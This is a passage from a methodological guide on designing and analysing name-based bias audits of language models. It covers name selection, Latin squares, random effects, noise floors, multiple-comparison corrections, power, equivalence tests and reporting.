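The difference between directors and trainees is −0.2 points with the generator's names and −5.0 points, the true effect, with shuffled names. The model is still 8 points more lenient with women, but with shuffled names this lowers the reporting rate by 4 points in both conditions, so it cancels out of the difference.

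Randomly assigning 50 women's and 50 men's names to the scenarios in each condition guarantees the balance. If a coin flip for each scenario instead gave women's names to 47 directors and 53 trainees, the difference would be about −4.5.

The researchers could also try to correct for gender in the original data by comparing directors and trainees whose names suggest the same gender. Among thieves with men's names, the model reports 55% of directors and 60% of trainees, again a difference of −5 points. But only ten directors have women's names, so the same comparison for women would be very imprecise. Adjusting for gender also leaves any differences in age or class that nobody coded, whereas drawing names at random balances everything a name suggests, on average.

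### Choosing names for a new test set

For a new test, names should come from a list that people have rated. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, instead had ChatGPT generate 36 names of startup founders, to capture a language model's associations with names. This makes some sense because the test is of a model, but the model under test may have different associations from ChatGPT's, and without ratings it is hard to know what else the names suggest. Facchini acknowledges that nobody checked how people or prediction tools would classify them.

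In the 600-name dataset from Crabtree and colleagues, 93.1% of raters thought Thomas Wagner was white and 89.1% thought Lakisha Jackson was Black. But the most recognisable names also differ widely in perceived education, income and citizenship. A researcher who wants to isolate race has to use slightly less recognisable names that match more closely on these traits. One who wants to measure race together with its usual associations can keep the most recognisable names.

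The 600 names in the dataset also reuse a small set of first names and surnames. Crabtree and colleagues combined ten first names with ten surnames for each of four racial groups, then added Asian surnames with English first names. A researcher who picks 50 full names for Black characters will therefore have at most ten different first names.

To match on class, the designer can take a name from one group, look for names in the other groups with similar education and income ratings, and drop the name if there is no close match. Names need matching on familiarity too. The ten volunteers who rated Morla and colleagues' names gave the Black names an average familiarity of 3.01 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for both the white and the Hispanic names. The volunteers also found the Black names easiest to pronounce, although these had the most syllables, so counting syllables is a poor substitute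 for asking people how easy a name is to pronounce.

To vary age, designers can use Johfre's candidate names for combinations of perceived age, race and gender. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) finds that even socially matched names can differ in how a model splits them into tokens, so designers should at least record how many tokens each name takes.

This matching matters most when the name itself is under study. In the seniority test, directors and trainees can share one pool of names, so it doesn't matter if some names suggest more education than others. The pool should still be large and varied.

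### Crossing names with scenarios

Well-matched names don't help if one group gets harder scenarios. The safest design runs every scenario with every name, as Vohra and Ravikiran did for their single applications. But the number of prompts grows quickly, and 100 scenarios with 40 names require 4,000 prompts before any repeats.

A Latin square is a cheaper arrangement in which each group appears once in every row and once in every column. This one uses four kinds of name and four thefts:

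| Scenario | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoices | Older woman | Older man | Younger woman | Younger man |
| Stolen laptops | Older man | Younger woman | Younger man | Older woman |
| Padded expenses | Younger woman | Younger man | Older woman | Older man |
| Missing cash | Younger man | Older woman | Older man | Younger woman |

Set 1 alone can't separate the effect of the person from the effect of the crime, because only the older woman fakes invoices. Across all four sets, every theft appears with every kind of name. If each cell uses a new name, 16 prompts cover 16 names, whereas running every scenario with every name would take 64 prompts. The designer can repeat the square with new names.

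Vohra and Ravikiran rotated names in their rankings using Graeco-Latin squares, which overlay two Latin squares so that each combination of two features, such as group and position, occurs equally often.

To measure the effect of seniority, each cell should become two prompts that give the thief the same name but make them a director in one and a trainee in the other. Any effect of a name such as Margaret is then present in both prompts, and subtracting one result from the other removes it. This is better than drawing separate names for directors and trainees, which leaves some chance imbalance between the two groups. The subtraction fails only if a name's effect differs by rank.

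### When to estimate a cue's effect

Randomising the names is enough for many tests. For example, researchers who want only the average effect of seniority don't need to know whether the model favours women.

Evaluators should estimate the effect of gender separately if the test is an audit of bias, the headline result is an absolute rate, or seniority might matter more for men than for women. Checking the last possibility requires estimating the difference between the seniority effects for men and women, which in a balanced test has twice the standard error of the average seniority effect. (A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.) Measuring the difference as precisely as the average therefore takes about four times as many independent answers.

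A reasonable compromise is to randomise everything, record every name and report the results by gender without drawing firm conclusions from them. Other researchers can then combine the results of several tests.

### Why more prompts cannot replace more names

Names within a group can have different effects. Suppose the model's reporting rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across women's names and the same across men's names. A researcher who picks five women's names may by chance choose five with low reporting rates, and more runs with the same five names won't correct for that.

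With *m* names in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups can't fall below:

**smallest possible standard error = 0.10 × √(2 ÷ m)**

This is 0.063 for 5 names per group and 0.020 for 50. The full formula also includes the noise in individual answers, which shrinks as the number of answers per name, *n*, increases:

**standard error = √[(2 ÷ m) × (variance between names + variance of answers ÷ n)]**

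The variance between names is 0.10², or 0.01. If the model reports the thief about half the time, the variance of its answers is about 0.24. The formula then gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Names per group | 10 answers per name | 100 answers per name | 1,000 answers per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.7 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Testing 50 names with 10 answers each takes 500 answers per group and gives a standard error of 3.7 points. Testing five names with 1,000 answers each takes 5,000 answers per group but gives a larger standard error of 6.4 points. *Power contours* (2019) states the general rule for psychology experiments that the number of stimuli limits what a study can detect, even with an infinite number of participants.

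Each run of Facchini's study made 5,400 calls to a model that decided whether to fund a startup, but each of the six ethnic or national origins had only six names, so the origin comparisons depend heavily on those names. The comparison between elite and other universities is more reliable because every founder appeared with both. The same is true of seniority if each name appears at both ranks.

The figure of 0.10 is invented, and the real variation depends on the test. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the estimated standard deviation between names was only 0.004 of the standard deviation of the scores, so five names per group would have been plenty. Morla and colleagues found more sensitivity to individual names in one hiring test, where removing one name, Allison Schroeder, changed the average spread between groups by 3.3 points out of 100. Before running the full test, researchers can pilot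 20 or 30 names to roughly estimate how much names matter.

### Treating names as a sample

The analysis also has to allow for this variation, and the usual way is to include random effects. In the seniority test, the model of the data would be:

**answer = baseline + effect of seniority + effect of gender + adjustment for this name + adjustment for this scenario + remaining noise**

The adjustments for names and scenarios are the random effects. The analysis estimates how widely these adjustments vary, rather than focusing on Margaret's in particular, and widens the margin of error because other names would have had other adjustments. Without random effects, the analysis would treat 1,000 answers about Margaret as if they were about 1,000 different women.

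Random effects reflect the fact that the researcher could have chosen other names. Despite the word "random", the researcher doesn't have to draw the names at random from all possible names, as *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains.

A simpler method often works as well. The researcher averages all the answers for each name, then compares the 50 averages for women's names with the 50 for men's. This makes it clear that the sample size is 50 per group, however many answers went into each average.

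Repeating scenarios causes the same problem. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers by putting 120 prompts to models 20 times each. Answers to the same prompt tended to be alike, with a correlation of 0.258. The effective sample size was therefore:

**2,400 ÷ [1 + (20 − 1) × 0.258] = about 407**

With very few scenarios, a convincing result can be impossible. For *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews wrote six cases. Even if all six had shown a difference in the same direction, their test would have given a *p*-value of 2 ÷ 64, or 0.031, which is too high to be significant after correcting for seven comparisons. They relied mainly on the 50 cases from a clinician instead.

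Random-effects analyses can fail. When Vohra and Ravikiran added data to their hiring rankings, one such analysis could not separate the variation between names from the effect of race. Its interval was five times as wide as before, despite four times as much data, so they switched to a simpler method for all their samples. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also warns that these methods become very unreliable with fewer than about five groups, such as four language models. Researchers should treat results from so few models as a description of those models only.

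### Comparing differences with noise

Researchers have to run identical prompts more than once to measure a model's noise floor, even when they set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Morla and colleagues sent the same request three times at temperature zero and got two different decisions.

Researchers also have to measure noise in the same way as the difference between groups. In their early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores for each profile with the gap between two identical runs. The gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is usually larger than the gap between two, even if names have no effect. For example, two dice differ by 1.9 on average, but the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1.

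Suppose that a model ignores names and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Then:

- the average gap between two runs is 1.128 × 2 = 2.3 points
- the average gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is 2.534 × 2 = 5.1 points

The second gap is about 2.25 times the first, even though there is no bias. The factor is 1.5 for three groups and 2.7 for ten. The ratio in the early draft was about 2.4, only slightly more than noise alone would produce.

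Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If each run has an independent 10% chance of producing a yes, two runs will differ 18% of the time, but at least one of six runs will differ from the others 47% of the time.

To correct this, researchers can use the variation between identical runs to simulate six scores with no group effect, then compare the gap between the six real group scores with the typical gap in the simulations. The faulty method found a gap between groups larger than the noise in 32 of 40 sets of results, and the corrected method found one in 10. Most of those 10 came from a model that hardly varied between runs, which makes the estimate of noise unreliable.

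A large gap also doesn't show that the same group consistently does worse. To check this, Morla and colleagues shuffled the six group labels within each profile thousands of times and recalculated each group's average. If the real averages differ more than almost all the shuffled ones, the pattern is unlikely to be chance. In one hiring test, Llama's gap was 1.9 times the noise, but the shuffle test found no consistent order among the groups. The small effects that did hold up in hiring had a consistent pattern but no unusually large gaps.

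For a future study of this kind, Morla and colleagues recommend running 36 profiles three times each rather than 50 profiles twice each. The two designs need a similar number of calls per group (108 and 100), and the third run gives a better estimate of the noise.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Holm's method and the Benjamini-Hochberg method are common corrections for multiple comparisons. Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false claim, and Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false claims among the positive results.

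For example, four comparisons might have *p*-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. Holm's method first compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, and 0.01 is below that limit. It then compares 0.02 with 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167, which 0.02 exceeds, so the procedure stops with one finding. Benjamini-Hochberg uses limits of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and accepts the first three results. Holm is the better choice when any false accusation of bias would do serious harm, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search that will lead to further testing.

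Researchers also have to decide which comparisons to count together, preferably before they see the results. Morla and colleagues disclosed how many results remained significant under three rules: four under the rule they used, six under the wording of their original plan (which counted some overlapping data twice), and three under a stricter correction. For the seniority test, the simplest plan is to name the comparison between directors and trainees as the main one in advance and label everything else exploratory.

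### When a test finds no difference

A test is commonly considered sensitive enough if it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance threshold, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. If scores vary between names with a standard deviation of 10 points, a test with five names per group has a standard error of 6.3 points. It can't reliably detect a group difference smaller than 17.7 points (2.8 × 6.3), however many prompts it uses. Detecting the invented 8-point effect of a woman's name would take at least 25 names per group.

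The 5-point effect of seniority is easier to handle, because each name can appear at both ranks. Detecting it would take roughly 1,560 independent answers per rank. Running ten scenarios 156 times each would not meet that requirement, because repeated answers to the same scenario are not independent.

Researchers can test the whole analysis by planting a known disparity in the data. For the seniority test, they could shuffle the labels "director" and "trainee" to remove any real effect, then change 5 of every 100 answers now labelled "director" from "reported" to "not reported". If the analysis usually misses this disparity, it would usually miss a real one of the same size.

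A planted disparity is a stricter check when it is smaller. Morla and colleagues' software includes a simulated model that takes 25 points off the scores for Black women's names, and a neutral one that treats all names alike. These check that the code works, but a 25-point penalty is about ten times the largest significant gap in their real data. Vohra and Ravikiran planted much smaller differences. Neither check shows that a model responds to the names, because the researchers changed the scores and not the prompts.

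To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, they choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then check whether the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

If the estimated difference is 0.5 points and the standard error is 1, the interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1, so the researchers can rule out a difference as large as the 3-point margin. If the standard error were 3, the interval would run from −4.4 to 5.4. The estimated difference would still not be statistically significant, but the true difference could easily be larger than the margin.

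The margin needs a justification. Young and Matthews used 1 point on the 10-point pain scale, half the change that patients with chronic pain tend to find important. They admit this is generous for detecting bias between groups, and also report results for margins of 0.5 and 0.25. A justified margin also can't make up for testing too few names. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) used only five name swaps per condition and found no sign that they mattered more than swaps of numerals or invented words. It says that this does not establish equivalence, and proposes a larger test with a margin fixed in advance.

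### Using several kinds of cue

Names, dialect and stated identities can lead to different conclusions about the same model, so a bias audit should use at least two kinds of cue and report the results for each separately.

Each kind of cue also needs its own control. If one prompt includes "The user is a Black woman", the comparison prompt should include an equally long statement about someone else. For dialect, researchers should check that the rewritten messages are equally clear and contain the same facts.

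In a test of something other than demographic effects, such as honesty, the designer can mix names, stated ages and hobbies freely, as long as each appears equally often in every condition.

### What to disclose

Readers need enough detail to check the cast of characters as well as the scores. They also need to know exactly which model gave the answers. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 a year apart, and its preference for founders from elite universities shrank to about four-fifths of its original size. A report should therefore include:

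- every name, where it came from and any ratings of what it suggests
- a table of the cues in each condition, and the method for assigning them
- separate counts of scenarios, names per group and repeated runs
- the exact versions of the generator and the model under test, with dates and settings
- how often answers changed between identical runs
- refusals and unusable answers in each condition
- how the analysis treated names and scenarios, and the correction for multiple comparisons
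- the smallest effect the test could detect, with the results of any planted disparities
- any equivalence margin, and which decisions came after the researchers had seen the data
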